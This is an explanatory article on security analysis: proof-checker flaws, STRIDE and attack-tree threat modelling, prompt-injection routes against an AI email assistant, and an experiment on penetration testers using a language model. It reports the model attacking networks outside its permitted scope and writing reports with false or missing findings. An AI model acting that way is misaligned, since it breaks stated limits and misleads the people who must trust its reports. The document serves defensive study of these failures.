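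Con-leche depends on some of the things it is meant to protect against. Lean's official kernel checked its proof, and Lean's compiler and runtime turn con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. A flaw in Lean's runtime is unlikely to also occur in Rust's, so a false proof is much less likely to pass both versions than the Lean version alone.

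A proof checker cannot verify that a theorem means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that weakens a statement is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because the weaker statement can still be proved. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code states the main theorem.

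### Searching the edge of a proof

An analyst can look for flaws like these by identifying what the proof doesn't cover and searching there. For a program such as lean-zip, the analyst first writes down which inputs the theorem covers and which it leaves out, such as files that lean-zip did not compress. Next, they note which modules in the source code have no theorems. This step would have led them to the archive reader. Then they list what the proof assumes is correct, including the compiler, the runtime, and the kernel that checked it.

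The most promising places to look are where untrusted data crosses from one of these parts to another. In lean-zip, that was the size field in the ZIP file. Extremely large numbers are worth trying there, because Lean's logic allows numbers of any size, while a machine stores many of them in 32 or 64 bits. The memory overflow and the failures in the reference counter and Trail of Bits' text function all occurred at numbers or counts that no ordinary user would reach.

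The analyst can also run two programs that are supposed to do the same thing and look for disagreements. Irving's example compares the kernel with compiled code. A presentation from Lean (2026) describes the Kernel Arena, a website that hosts independently written kernels so that a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone. This method misses bugs that one program copied from another. lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the Collatz flaw too, because its author had ported that part from the official kernel.

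Gopinathan cites an earlier example of bugs outside the proved code. A 2011 study tested CompCert, a C compiler with a partial proof of correctness, and found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the optimisation stages that the proof covered.

Gopinathan's experiment is weaker support for the method than it may seem, because the experiment did not use the method. Gopinathan removed the theorems, which were the best guide to where the proof stopped, and the fuzzers searched the whole program. The result shows where the flaws were in one program, but not that an analyst who knew the proof's limits would have found them sooner. The post also shows how easy it is to get those limits wrong. It says that nobody had verified the archive reader, yet it describes the code given to Claude, which included that reader, as purely verified.

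Extending a proof changes where to look for errors next. Now that con-leche has its own proof, de Moura expects any remaining errors of this kind to be in Lean's compiler or runtime, and wants to verify parts of the compiler too.

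## Do threat modelling methods help people find more threats?

Aim Labs took about three months to work out how to attack Copilot. Few companies can have specialists study every new design for that long, so many use threat modelling, a structured search of a design for things that could go wrong. The best-known method is Microsoft's STRIDE, which researchers have tested with about 200 students and a few professionals. Their experiments measured how many threats novices found and missed with STRIDE, but can't show whether it helps, because none included a group that searched the same design without a method.

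### How STRIDE works

STRIDE begins with a data flow diagram, a drawing of how information moves through a system. The diagram shows external entities (people and outside systems), processes (running programs), data stores, and data flows (arrows between the other elements). Lines across the arrows mark trust boundaries. The analyst also writes down assumptions, such as whether an attacker can listen to network traffic.

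The analyst then checks the diagram for six kinds of threat, whose initials spell the method's name. The definitions below follow *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen. The last column applies them to an email assistant that reads someone's mail, searches their private files and sends replies.

| Threat | Meaning | Question about the email assistant |
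|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as another person or program | Can a stranger's email seem to come from the user's manager? |
| Tampering | Changing data or programs without permission | Can someone alter the files that the assistant searches? |
| Repudiation | Doing something and being able to deny it | Can the user deny having asked for a message to go out? |
| Information disclosure | Obtaining private information | Can an outsider obtain the contents of a private file? |
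| Denial of service | Making something unavailable | Can a flood of long emails stop the assistant from working? |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Can someone who may only send email get the assistant to do what only the user may ask for? |

In the version called STRIDE-per-element, the analyst examines each element separately. All six threats apply to a process. Only spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity, while tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows. A simple diagram of the email assistant might have two external entities (the user and an outside sender), two processes (the assistant and a mail server), two data stores (the mailbox and the files) and eight data flows. The number of questions is then

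2 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 8 × 3 = 46

A catalogue of 12 "threat trees" breaks these questions down into more specific ones, so the full list is much longer.

In STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst considers each arrow together with the elements at both ends, such as the mailbox passing an email to the assistant. This version has a larger chart of which threats apply where and, according to its documentation, is hard to use without it.

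### What STRIDE would miss in the email assistant

The question about elevation of privilege leads to prompt injection if the analyst knows that a language model may obey text in an email. An analyst who doesn't know this could reason that strangers can't ask the assistant for anything because they have no account, and move on. Someone who doesn't know that packet sizes can reveal the topic of a conversation will probably answer the question about information disclosure by saying that the connection is encrypted.

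The diagram can also omit the route by which data escapes. In EchoLeak, the data left when the victim's browser fetched an image. If the analyst draws an arrow from the assistant to the user but none to the attacker's server, STRIDE won't lead them to examine that route.

Examining each element separately also hides dangerous combinations such as Willison's lethal trifecta, because the mailbox and the assistant can each pass inspection alone. STRIDE-per-interaction comes closer to revealing them because it considers the mailbox and the assistant together, but the attack path runs through more than two elements.

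Some of these problems come from the diagrams. Van den Berghe and Joosen argue that data flow diagrams are poor at showing security measures, the data itself, different levels of detail, and where each part of the system runs. For example, the arrow from the mailbox to the assistant looks the same whether an email came from a colleague or a stranger.

The written assumptions can also remove threats from the list. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, one team assumed that a data store had unlimited capacity, which ruled out some denial-of-service attacks. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) cites an earlier finding that students used most of their assumptions either to justify a threat or to eliminate one. STRIDE gets people to write down some of their assumptions, which is useful, but the analysis then relies on those assumptions being true. If one is false, the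 analyst may cross out a real threat.

### An attack tree for the same assistant

An attack tree starts with what the attacker wants. Under this goal, the analyst writes the ways of achieving it, then the ways of achieving each of those, until the steps are specific enough to check. At some branches the attacker needs only one of the steps, and at others they need all of them. A small tree for the email assistant might look like this:

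- Read a private file from outside the company (any one of these)
  - Log in as the user
  - Get the assistant to give the file away (all of these)
    - Put an instruction where the assistant will read it (any one of these)
      - In an email
      - In an attachment
      - In a document shared with the user
    - Get the assistant to obey the instruction
    - Get the contents out (any one of these)
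      - In a reply to the attacker
      - In the address of an image
      - In a link that the user clicks

The tree connects the entry points to the exits, which STRIDE's separate questions don't do. It contains 3 × 3 = 9 attack paths through the assistant. It also helps compare defences. Removing the assistant's ability to send email would leave six of the nine paths open, whereas ensuring that it never obeyed such instructions would block them all.

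But a tree contains only the goals and steps that somebody thought of. This one leaves out an attacker who wants the assistant to send a fake invoice to the user's colleagues, a threat the analyst might find by asking STRIDE's question about spoofing. If the analyst had never heard of leaks through images, the tree would have two exits instead of three and would look just as complete.

*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) summarises two experiments, one with practitioners and one with students, that compared attack trees with misuse cases. Misuse cases are written accounts of how someone could abuse each function of a system. People did better with attack trees in both experiments, but the difference in the number of threats the practitioners found was not statistically significant.

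### What students found and overlooked

In the main part of their study, Scandariato and colleagues asked 41 master's students, in ten teams, to apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's online system. The students attended lectures on the method, began in a four-hour class, and had about ten days to finish at home. Two experts then compared each report with the threats in STRIDE's catalogue that applied to the system. They calculated

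precision = correct threats / all threats the team reported

recall = correct threats / (correct threats + overlooked threats)

On average, a team of students reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. An average of 81% of the threats a team reported were correct (precision), and teams found an average of 36% of the threats the experts were looking for (recall). Each correct threat took about 33 minutes of one person's time to identify, not counting the time to document it.

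Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 of 55 threats, and another found 8 of 60. The teams had received the same STRIDE training, so the training alone doesn't explain the difference. Neither the time they spent nor the size of their diagrams explained how many correct threats they found.

### Two versions of STRIDE

*Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2018) describes an experiment in which students were randomly assigned to the per-element or the per-interaction version. Recall was 62% for the per-element teams and 49% for the per-interaction teams, a statistically significant difference. The teams did not differ significantly in precision or in the number of correct threats found per hour. The per-interaction teams' lower recall may be because beginners find it harder to consider pairs of elements. These teams also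 drew larger diagrams, which gave them more to analyse.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, most working in pairs, who analysed a home-monitoring system. This time the per-interaction teams did slightly better, but the difference was again not significant. The table shows the results of all three experiments.

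| Experiment | Version | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues | Earlier form of per-element | 81% | 36% | 1.8 |
| Tuma | Per-element | 62% | 62% | 4.35 |
| Tuma | Per-interaction | 58% | 49% | 3.27 |
| Replication | Per-element | 40% | Not measured | 2.5 |
| Replication | Per-interaction | 43% | Not measured | 3.57 |

The last column is misleading unless you know how each experiment counted hours. Scandariato and colleagues added up every team member's hours, but the later experiments seem to have timed the team as a whole. Tuma's teams had four or five members, so 4.35 threats per hour is about one per person per hour.

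A small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good. In the replication, Mbaka and Tuma therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They decided that differences of up to half a threat per hour, or five percentage points of precision, would not matter. The data failed the test on both measures. This means only that the data can't show equivalence, so Mbaka and Tuma go too far when they conclude that the two versions are not equivalent. The experiment doesn't show which version is better, or whether they are about the same.

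The data were noisy. At least one team in each group listed many threats without describing them, and the researchers counted these as incorrect. The per-element teams averaged 11.25 incorrect threats each, but the average would have been about 6.5 without one team that had 63. The replication also did not measure recall, so it did not retest the one significant difference in the original experiment.

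### Threats that nobody foresaw

Recall in these experiments means the share of the threats in an answer key that a team found. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it clearly matched an entry in STRIDE's catalogue, was realistic, and was consistent with the team's assumptions. Under these rules, a real attack that was missing from the catalogue would have counted as an error and lowered the team's score, even though it would be the most valuable answer for someone looking for unexpected attack paths.

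*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tests threat modelling tools on two practice applications that contain 70 deliberate flaws in total. The researchers compared the tools' results with these flaws rather than with a list of threats written by experts, because experts disagree and overlook things. They gave the tools only the applications' diagrams and descriptions, then counted how many of the flaws the tools' threats covered. Microsoft's tool, which applies STRIDE automatically, covered 39. The researchers' own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses the language model GPT-5, covered 65 in its best configuration.

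Scoring a tool against planted flaws is better than relying on an expert's opinion, because the flaws are known to exist. But any other threat leaves the score unchanged, whether it is an important discovery or irrelevant, so a tool can score well by producing a very long list. GPT-5 may also have been trained on these public applications. The researchers renamed them to reduce that risk, but a model might still recognise the design.

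A fairer test of foresight would use a new system before anyone had published its flaws. The researchers would seal the participants' reports and score them a year or two later against the attacks people had found by then. They could also test unexpected threats on the running system, as Aim Labs did with Copilot, instead of checking them against a list. Both would take much longer than marking a class exercise.

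### Diagrams and AI advice for judging threats

After finding possible threats, somebody must decide which ones are real. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to sort real threats from invented ones. Students with a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, did not do significantly better when they also had a data flow diagram, though they considered it useful.

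Mbaka and Tuma's 2024 study added advice from a language model. It is a registered report, so the researchers published their plan before collecting the main data. In a pilot with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they divided 41 students into four groups and showed them 20 threats to two common software tasks, 10 of them real and 10 bogus. The last column of the table combines the pilot's averages into the number of threats that participants judged correctly.

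| Help | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Data flow diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the model accepted more real threats and more bogus ones. Those with both kinds of help did barely better than random guessing, which would get 10 right on average. Everyone who consulted the model went with its first answer. Each group had about ten students, so these differences could partly be chance. Current models would give much better advice, but that would not help someone notice when the advice was wrong.

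The answer key also had a weakness. One threat the researchers counted as bogus was that an attacker without special permissions could submit code to a GitHub repository. Their reason was that GitHub lets owners protect a repository's branches against this, but the protection works only if the owner has turned it on. A student who realised the owner might have left it off could have accepted the threat for a good reason and lost a point.

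The final results agree with the pilot's finding that extra help was not clearly useful. Mbaka (2025), in *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, summarises them as "Some not better than none" and "More not better than some". Mbaka also reports that diagrams and language models were equivalent. The summary omits the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how large a benefit the experiment could have missed.

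### How experienced people search

Professionals are harder to recruit than students, so studies of them are small. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) observed seven practitioners at the vehicle maker Volvo as they analysed a system for updating a vehicle's software from a phone. A team of three used STRIDE, in which analysts look for threats first and rank them afterwards. A team of four used a variant called eSTRIDE, in which analysts first decide what is most valuable and then trace only that through the system diagram.

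The two teams found correct threats at similar rates, but the eSTRIDE team found twice as many high-priority ones. It also worked out attacks in more detail and spent longer discussing whether they were feasible. The STRIDE team found more threats of medium and low priority and finished early. Because only one team used each method, differences between the teams' members could explain these results just as well as differences between the methods.

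The researchers later repeated the comparison at a second automotive company, with eight people who knew their system well but considered themselves novices in security. These teams found about six correct threats an hour, compared with about three at Volvo. But the more experienced analysts at Volvo found a larger share of the high-priority threats, whichever method they used. They also often discussed feasibility, which the novices seldom did. Ranking the two companies by threats found per hour would therefore put them in the wrong order for anyone who cared mostly about serious attacks.

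Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018), in *Hackers vs. Testers*, interviewed 25 people who look for security flaws, some as software testers and some as independent hackers. Both groups described similar processes but got different results. The interviews suggest this was largely because their experience had given them different knowledge of security. If so, teaching testers the hackers' process would achieve little, since they already follow a similar one.

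People who attack language models seem to work less systematically. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed practitioners and identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They describe the activity as manual, dependent on team effort, and driven largely by curiosity and fun. Varonis worked in a similar way when it kept asking Copilot about itself until one answer included a setting worth trying. Interviews can't show which techniques find the most flaws, but they record tricks that would not occur to someone looking only at a diagram.

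### Should designers think like attackers?

Bruce Schneier, who noticed that an ant farm company would mail live ants to any address it was given, doubts that this habit of looking for possible misuse is easy to teach. Adam Shostack, who wrote a standard book on threat modelling, thinks it is a mistake to ask designers to think this way.

Shostack, in *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, points out that understanding how other people think is hard even for experts. American intelligence analysts, despite billions of dollars in funding, underestimated how divided Libya's tribes were. A software developer is far less likely to predict the priorities of a foreign military hacking unit. When Shostack advised people at Microsoft to think like an attacker in 2006, a developer told him bluntly that he had no idea how an attacker thought and needed something he could use.

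Shostack wants people to start from what they are building. His consulting firm organises the work around four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? Dandy, writing for the firm in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, argues that these questions work for any kind of system, including an AI model. Shostack wants defenders to pay attention to what real attackers do, but he doesn't think they need to imagine being one.

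Both men think that most people can't readily adopt an attacker's point of view, and Shostack's answer is to give them something easier to do. Sometimes this works very well. Even someone with no special talent for thinking like an attacker, if they applied STRIDE's spoofing question to the customer in the ant farm's design, would have to ask whether the person filling in the card is the person who will get the ants.

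But the student teams' recall ranged from 13% to 96%, even though they all used structured questions and had the same training. This gives some support to Schneier's view, although the weaker teams may have lacked something other than a mindset. Votipka and colleagues' interviews suggest that it was knowledge. The email assistant example does too, because the right question doesn't help someone who doesn't know that a model may follow instructions in an email. Facts like that are fairly easy to teach. A course could combine Shostack's questions with a collection of real attacks, then test whether students do better than with the questions alone.

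### Methods designed for AI

Several organisations have tried to supply this knowledge for AI systems. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that people use to attack these systems. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains that ATLAS divides an attack into steps and lists common ways to carry out each one. Defenders take a known attack and check whether every step would be possible on their own product.

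The three Intel researchers see two problems with this. Defenders have to repeat the analysis for each new attack, and they need to know about every part of the system, although they often can't see how another company trained or runs the model. The researchers propose starting instead from the things worth protecting. They list eight kinds, such as the model's inputs, outputs and training data, and nine degrees of power an attacker could have over each. The analyst works out these powers once and can then use the results to assess many attacks.

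In the email assistant, a stranger can write anything in an email, and the email becomes part of the model's input. The stranger can contribute to the input, but can't read or replace all of it, and can use it to influence the output. If the output makes the assistant send a message, the stranger influences that too. This analysis follows the attack from one part of the system to the next, which STRIDE-per-element doesn't do. The list of powers also includes inferring something about an asset without reading it, which would prompt an analyst to consider side channels such as packet sizes. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues illustrate the method on a business system that answers questions from stored documents. Their example shows that people can apply the method, but not that it helps them find more threats.

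The experiment with practice applications comes closest to a comparative test of such catalogues. One was a bank with an AI customer-support agent that had ten known flaws. Microsoft's tool missed all ten, and Adamov and colleagues report that the best versions of ThreMoLIA, which draws on ATLAS and similar lists, covered them all. But ThreMoLIA also had GPT-5 and extra documentation, so we can't tell from this result how much the catalogues contributed.

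*MATRA* (2026) describes a method for AI agents that combines several of these ideas. The analyst first assesses how bad it would be to lose each asset, then draws attack trees to estimate how likely each loss is. The paper applies the method to a personal assistant that runs on OpenClaw, software for AI agents, and quantifies how much the risk falls when the owner restricts the agent's network access and gives it only the permissions it needs. Both measures limit the damage after an injection succeeds, which few of the safeguards in Truong-Le and colleagues' review were meant to do. The evidence again comes from one deployment.

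Estimating likelihoods is risky in its own way. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* warns against ranking threats by impact multiplied by likelihood, because a very low likelihood can make a terrible outcome look unimportant. If a failure happens once in a million conversations and a product has a billion conversations a day, it will happen about

10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000 times a day

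Microsoft suggests prioritising threats by severity and using their likelihood to choose the response. Rare failures might go to a person for review, while frequent ones need automatic controls.

The guidance also recommends studying the system as it operates instead of relying on the design documents, and mapping every place where outside data enters. It treats the process that assembles the model's prompt as a security boundary, because designers tend to make assumptions there without noticing. In the email assistant, this process combines the stranger's email with the private files. A standard data flow diagram would probably not show this step separately, but include it in a single process called "assistant".

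Dandy complains that engineers who work through long AI catalogues often end up with threats they already knew about, or with findings too academic to act on. The firm's alternative, PHANTOM-B, is a list of AI threats that fits on a wallet card and leaves out anything ordinary threat modelling should catch. The complaint is based on work with clients, and the firm sells training and is promoting a new edition of Shostack's book. Neither Dandy nor Microsoft reports an experiment comparing people who used the new method with people who did not.

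## Penetration testers with and without a language model

Unlike the STRIDE experiments, the experiment on AI assistance in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a comparison group. The researchers recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission to report its weaknesses. Half could use a language model and half could not. The testers with the model found far more on average, but nearly all of those who reached the internal network got in the same way. Two testers without the model got in by a route that nobody with the model managed to use.

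### Eight hours on the same network

The researchers paired testers with similar experience, then picked one from each pair at random to use the model. In each group, 13 of the 20 testers had extensive experience or a sustained record of independent testing. Each tester worked for eight hours on an identical copy of a practice network and received about $150.

The network had an outer zone that faced the Internet and three internal zones behind a firewall. To attack an internal machine, a tester first had to break into something further out and attack from there. Testers started with one network address and a statement of what they were allowed to attack. They did not know which machines, programs or flaws the network contained, so they had to decide where to look and when to give up on a lead.

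The model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running inside Claude Code. The researchers chose it partly because it seldom interrupted authorised tests with safety refusals. They also ran this setup once without a human, under the same rules and testing budget.

Each distinct finding earned points for its severity:

| Severity | Points | What the tester demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | Complete control of a target or its main function |
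| High | 5 | Substantial access or exposure of sensitive data, without complete control |
| Medium | 3 | A real effect, but with limited scope or privileges |
| Low | 2 | A minor weakness with little effect |
| Informational | 1 | Useful security information, with no demonstrated exploitation |

A tester's score was the sum of these points, so someone who took complete control of one machine and found two minor weaknesses would score 8 + 2 + 2 = 12. Two experts rated the findings separately and agreed on 115 of the 128. A third expert helped settle the rest.

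The experts built the list of 128 findings from what the testers and the model had demonstrated, not from an answer key, and checked the evidence for each one first. An unforeseen attack could therefore earn full points, whereas it would have counted as an error in the STRIDE study by Scandariato and colleagues.

### What the model added

| | Testers with the model | Testers without it | The model alone (one run) |
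|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 | |
| Best score | 135 | 158 | |
| Mean number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Median number of findings | 14 | 2 | |
| Reached an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Went outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the model had both the higher score and more findings. High and Critical findings account for most of the difference between the two mean scores (30.55 of 39.20 points), although they made up a smaller share of the findings with the model (61%) than without it (73%).

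The highest score, 158, went to someone working without the model. The mean score in that group was twice the median because a few people did very well while most found little. The three people in the group who reached the internal network had findings on an average of 8.00 targets, compared with 7.77 for the 13 who reached it with the model. The model seems to have helped mainly by getting more people into the internal network, although three people are too few to say much about what happens after that.

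Working alone, the model scored above the average of either group without reaching any internal machine. It kept exploring SeaCMS, a program for managing websites, and collected its 22 findings in the outer zone. A company would probably worry more about one intruder in its core systems than about many flaws on its public website, but a score that adds up findings doesn't capture this. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the number of findings and the depth of the break-in as separate results. They ran the model alone only once, and it might have left SeaCMS sooner in another run.

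### Who found what

The testers with the model found 104 distinct weaknesses between them, and those without it found 62. Both groups found 46 of these, so 58 came only from testers with the model and 16 only from testers without it. Together, the two groups found 120 of the 128 weaknesses on the full list. The other eight must have come from the model working alone, even though 40 people had searched the same network.

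Of the 16 findings that came only from unaided testers, ten were rated High and one Critical, which is roughly the usual proportion for that group. Still, a company that could hire only one of the two groups would learn much more from the group with the model.

It is harder to say what the unaided testers would add to a team that already had the model. Together, the two groups found 15% more than the group with the model did alone, but they also had twice as many people. Another 20 testers with the model might have added just as much. To settle this, researchers would have to compare a mixed team of 40 with 40 testers who all had the model.

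Findings also recurred more often among testers with the model. Their reports contained 306 accepted findings, an average of about three per distinct weakness, compared with just under two in the other group. This is weak evidence that the model made people search alike, because repeats become more common as testers report more findings from a limited number of weaknesses.

### Twelve testers through one door

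The routes into the internal network are better evidence. Of the 13 testers who got inside with the model's help, 12 came in through GoFinance, an application in the outer zone. Two of the three who got inside without it broke in through the gateway, which ran a network operating system called VyOS. Only one tester with the model tried the gateway, after explicitly telling the model to attack it. When that failed, the model tried another approach and eventually got in through GoFinance.

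Sixteen testers got inside in all. If having the model made no difference to the route, the chance that both gateway users would happen to be among the three without it is

3/16 × 2/15 = 1/40

This is suggestive, but the calculation is based on only two people and tests the most striking pattern, which was chosen after the results were known. GoFinance may simply have been the easiest way in. The result also doesn't show that unaided testers search more widely, since two of the three used the same route as each other.

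Yu and colleagues conclude that attack paths tend to repeat when testers use the same model. This is plausible because all 20 testers, despite their different backgrounds, relied on the model for their picture of the network. They began by handing it the whole task, then based their next decisions on its reports of what it had found, which leads looked promising and which had run out.

This also fits how penetration testers work. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) describes how penetration testing often consists of matching familiar patterns, and distinguishes it from research that looks for new attack vectors. Over 90% of the world's thousand largest companies use the same Microsoft software, Active Directory, to manage user accounts, so testers can reuse techniques that worked at other companies. A model that has learned many such patterns could be very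 good at penetration testing and still lead every tester to the same few patterns.

### Redirecting the search

The researchers counted 1,131 interventions, from 8 to 182 per tester, in which the tester approved a step, chose the next one, supplied information, asked for a check, corrected a mistake or set a limit. The model continued on the same path after 65% of these, switched to another path after 31% and added a new line of attack after 4%. Telling the model what to do next or what to stop doing changed its path most often, after 45% of such interventions compared with 16% of the others.

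Some of these changes mattered a lot. One tester noticed that work on SeaCMS had stalled and sent the model back to GoFinance, which led to the internal network. The model working alone had nobody to redirect it. Another tester's model reported that it had exhausted the possible attacks. The tester asked it to keep looking and search more broadly, and it found a way in. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

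A model's statement that no attack route remains reflects only what it has tried, so it is weak evidence about the network. But testers also made mistakes. One misread some routing information, and the model pointed out the error.

Testers who intervened more often generally scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.70). This doesn't show that intervening raised their scores, because a tester who is making progress has more decisions to make. The amount the model computed predicted scores less well. Two testers used about the same amount of computation, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, below the median for testers without a model, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135.

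These interventions helped people get inside, but they are less useful for finding unusual paths, since the tester who left SeaCMS and the one who tried the gateway both entered through GoFinance. A human who redirects the model towards the most promising lead will improve the result without making it more varied. Variety probably requires deliberate effort, such as writing down ideas before consulting the model, giving different testers different models, or closing a route once someone has found it and asking for another. Yu and colleagues tested none of these methods.

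### Straying out of bounds

The testers had permission to test only part of the network. Fifteen of the 20 testers with the model attacked or scanned something outside that part, compared with two of the 20 without the model. Testers with the model made 505 such attempts, and those without it made 8. Four testers made 87% of the 505, but excluding those four and their partners in the other group still leaves 11 of 16 testers with the model who went outside the permitted part, compared with 2 of 16 without it. The model working alone made 73 such attempts.

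Every tester had told the model at the start what it was allowed to attack. In one test, it found a network outside the permitted scope while testing two permitted ones, and tested it too without requesting permission. In another, it listed a forbidden network among several options, and the tester picked it. The model later identified this network as outside the original permission but continued because the tester had approved it. In a third test, it at first refused to touch forbidden networks but later did.

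The failed premise here was that a model will keep to a limit because someone has stated it. Having a person in charge was not enough either, because one instruction can set off a long series of actions on several machines. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope outside the model, for example with network rules that block connections to anything not on the list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the same advice for agents in general.

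### Reports that need checking

All 20 testers with the model also used it to write their reports, and the experts rejected 25.5% of the findings in them. Some were not separate findings, and others lacked evidence. One report described taking over a user's account through a password-reset flaw, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. Another listed the wrong machine as the source of passwords the tester had extracted. The model also left out results from earlier in the day, which two testers recovered by asking it to go back through its notes.

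The paper gives no matching percentage for the testers without the model, but its figures imply that the experts rejected about 27 of their 139 findings, or 19%. The model's reports were therefore somewhat less accurate, but the increase in volume is a bigger change for whoever has to check them. The experts had to examine 411 claims from the testers with the model, nearly three times as many. The evidence for a single claim was often spread over several files, and the 20 tests left 2,250 files.

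Using the model cost roughly $7.50 per tester, or about 5% of what the testers earned. At that price, most companies would accept some extra checking, but they should budget for it.

### What practitioners say

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 penetration testers, who had a median of three years' experience. In the previous year, 95% had used a language model in their work. For analysing vulnerabilities and choosing where to attack, 93% used one in at least about a quarter of cases, but only 44% thought a model could do this with little or no checking.

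Among the 60 respondents who mostly give the model a goal and let it plan the attack, the main complaint was that it strays beyond safe or permitted limits, which 43% named as one of their most frequent problems. The other respondents had a different main complaint, and only one of the 18 who use a model just for small pieces of help named this problem. This agrees with what happened in the experiment.

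Even if a model could carry out every technical step by itself, 85% of the practitioners surveyed would still want a person involved. Most of them wanted a person to control risk (65.5%) or check results (53.5%), and fewer wanted one to make decisions about the attack or understand the environment (40.8%). These practitioners value human judgement more as a safeguard than as a source of ideas. They may also have an interest in believing that their work remains necessary. The researchers recruited them through security communities and personal contacts, and about 96% of the responses came from Internet addresses in mainland China, so practice elsewhere may differ.

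### How far the experiment reaches

The experiment used one network, one model and one working day. On a network with several equally easy entrances, testers with the same model might have spread out more. Another model might have led testers to a different entrance. If so, two testers with different models would complement each other better than two with the same model. Because the study used only one model, it can't show how much of the convergence came from the model and how much from the network.

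The scores also say nothing about originality. Each of the 12 people who came through GoFinance earned as much for it as they would have if nobody else had thought of it. A measure of unusual findings could divide the points for each finding by the number of testers who made it:

originality = s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + sₖ/nₖ

where s is a finding's severity points and n is how many testers found it. A High finding that only one person made would then count for 5, and one that 12 people made for about 0.4. Rarity is an imperfect sign of originality, because a finding may be rare only because it was tedious to reach, but this would at least give credit to the people who took the gateway.

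### What AI systems find without testers

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was not among the strongest models of late 2026, so its failure to get inside on its own is weak evidence of what those models can do. In September, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity. Kovacs (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* that a model with this rating can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

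Soon afterwards, in mid-October 2026, OpenAI began the largest published search. Its AI agents examined the kernel of Linux, an operating system that runs Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers. *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the agents found 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw.

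Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, describes how agents built the exploits. One group picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel's 40 million lines. A second group listed 2,308 possible flaws in this code within 12 hours. Others tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. A further group tried to turn the most promising flaws into working attacks, with Linux's standard protections switched on. Human researchers review each attack and patch before OpenAI reports it to Linux's maintainers.

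These agents made a mistake similar to one in Yu's experiment. In an early run they claimed 200 successful attacks, but in 20 of them they had taken control through an unknown flaw instead of the intended one. Their explanations of those 20 attacks were wrong, and a patch based on them would not have fixed the flaw the agents had actually used. OpenAI added an independent check that each attack uses the intended flaw.

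Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so well on existing security benchmarks that Anthropic began testing whether it could find unknown flaws in real software. In November, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported that AI had helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Finding a flaw no longer takes much skill. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on in six hours. The add-on was used by more than 40,000 websites.

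### New flaws and new kinds of flaw

Most of these are new examples of familiar mistakes. When someone tried Mythos on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found a single minor flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, and that AI tools were finding more errors of known kinds but no new kinds. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, others replied that the result reflected curl's existing security more than Mythos's ability. That is a fair point, since searching well-examined code can't show how much a model would find elsewhere. But it doesn't answer Stenberg's remark about kinds of error, because a tool can find many flaws without finding a new kind.

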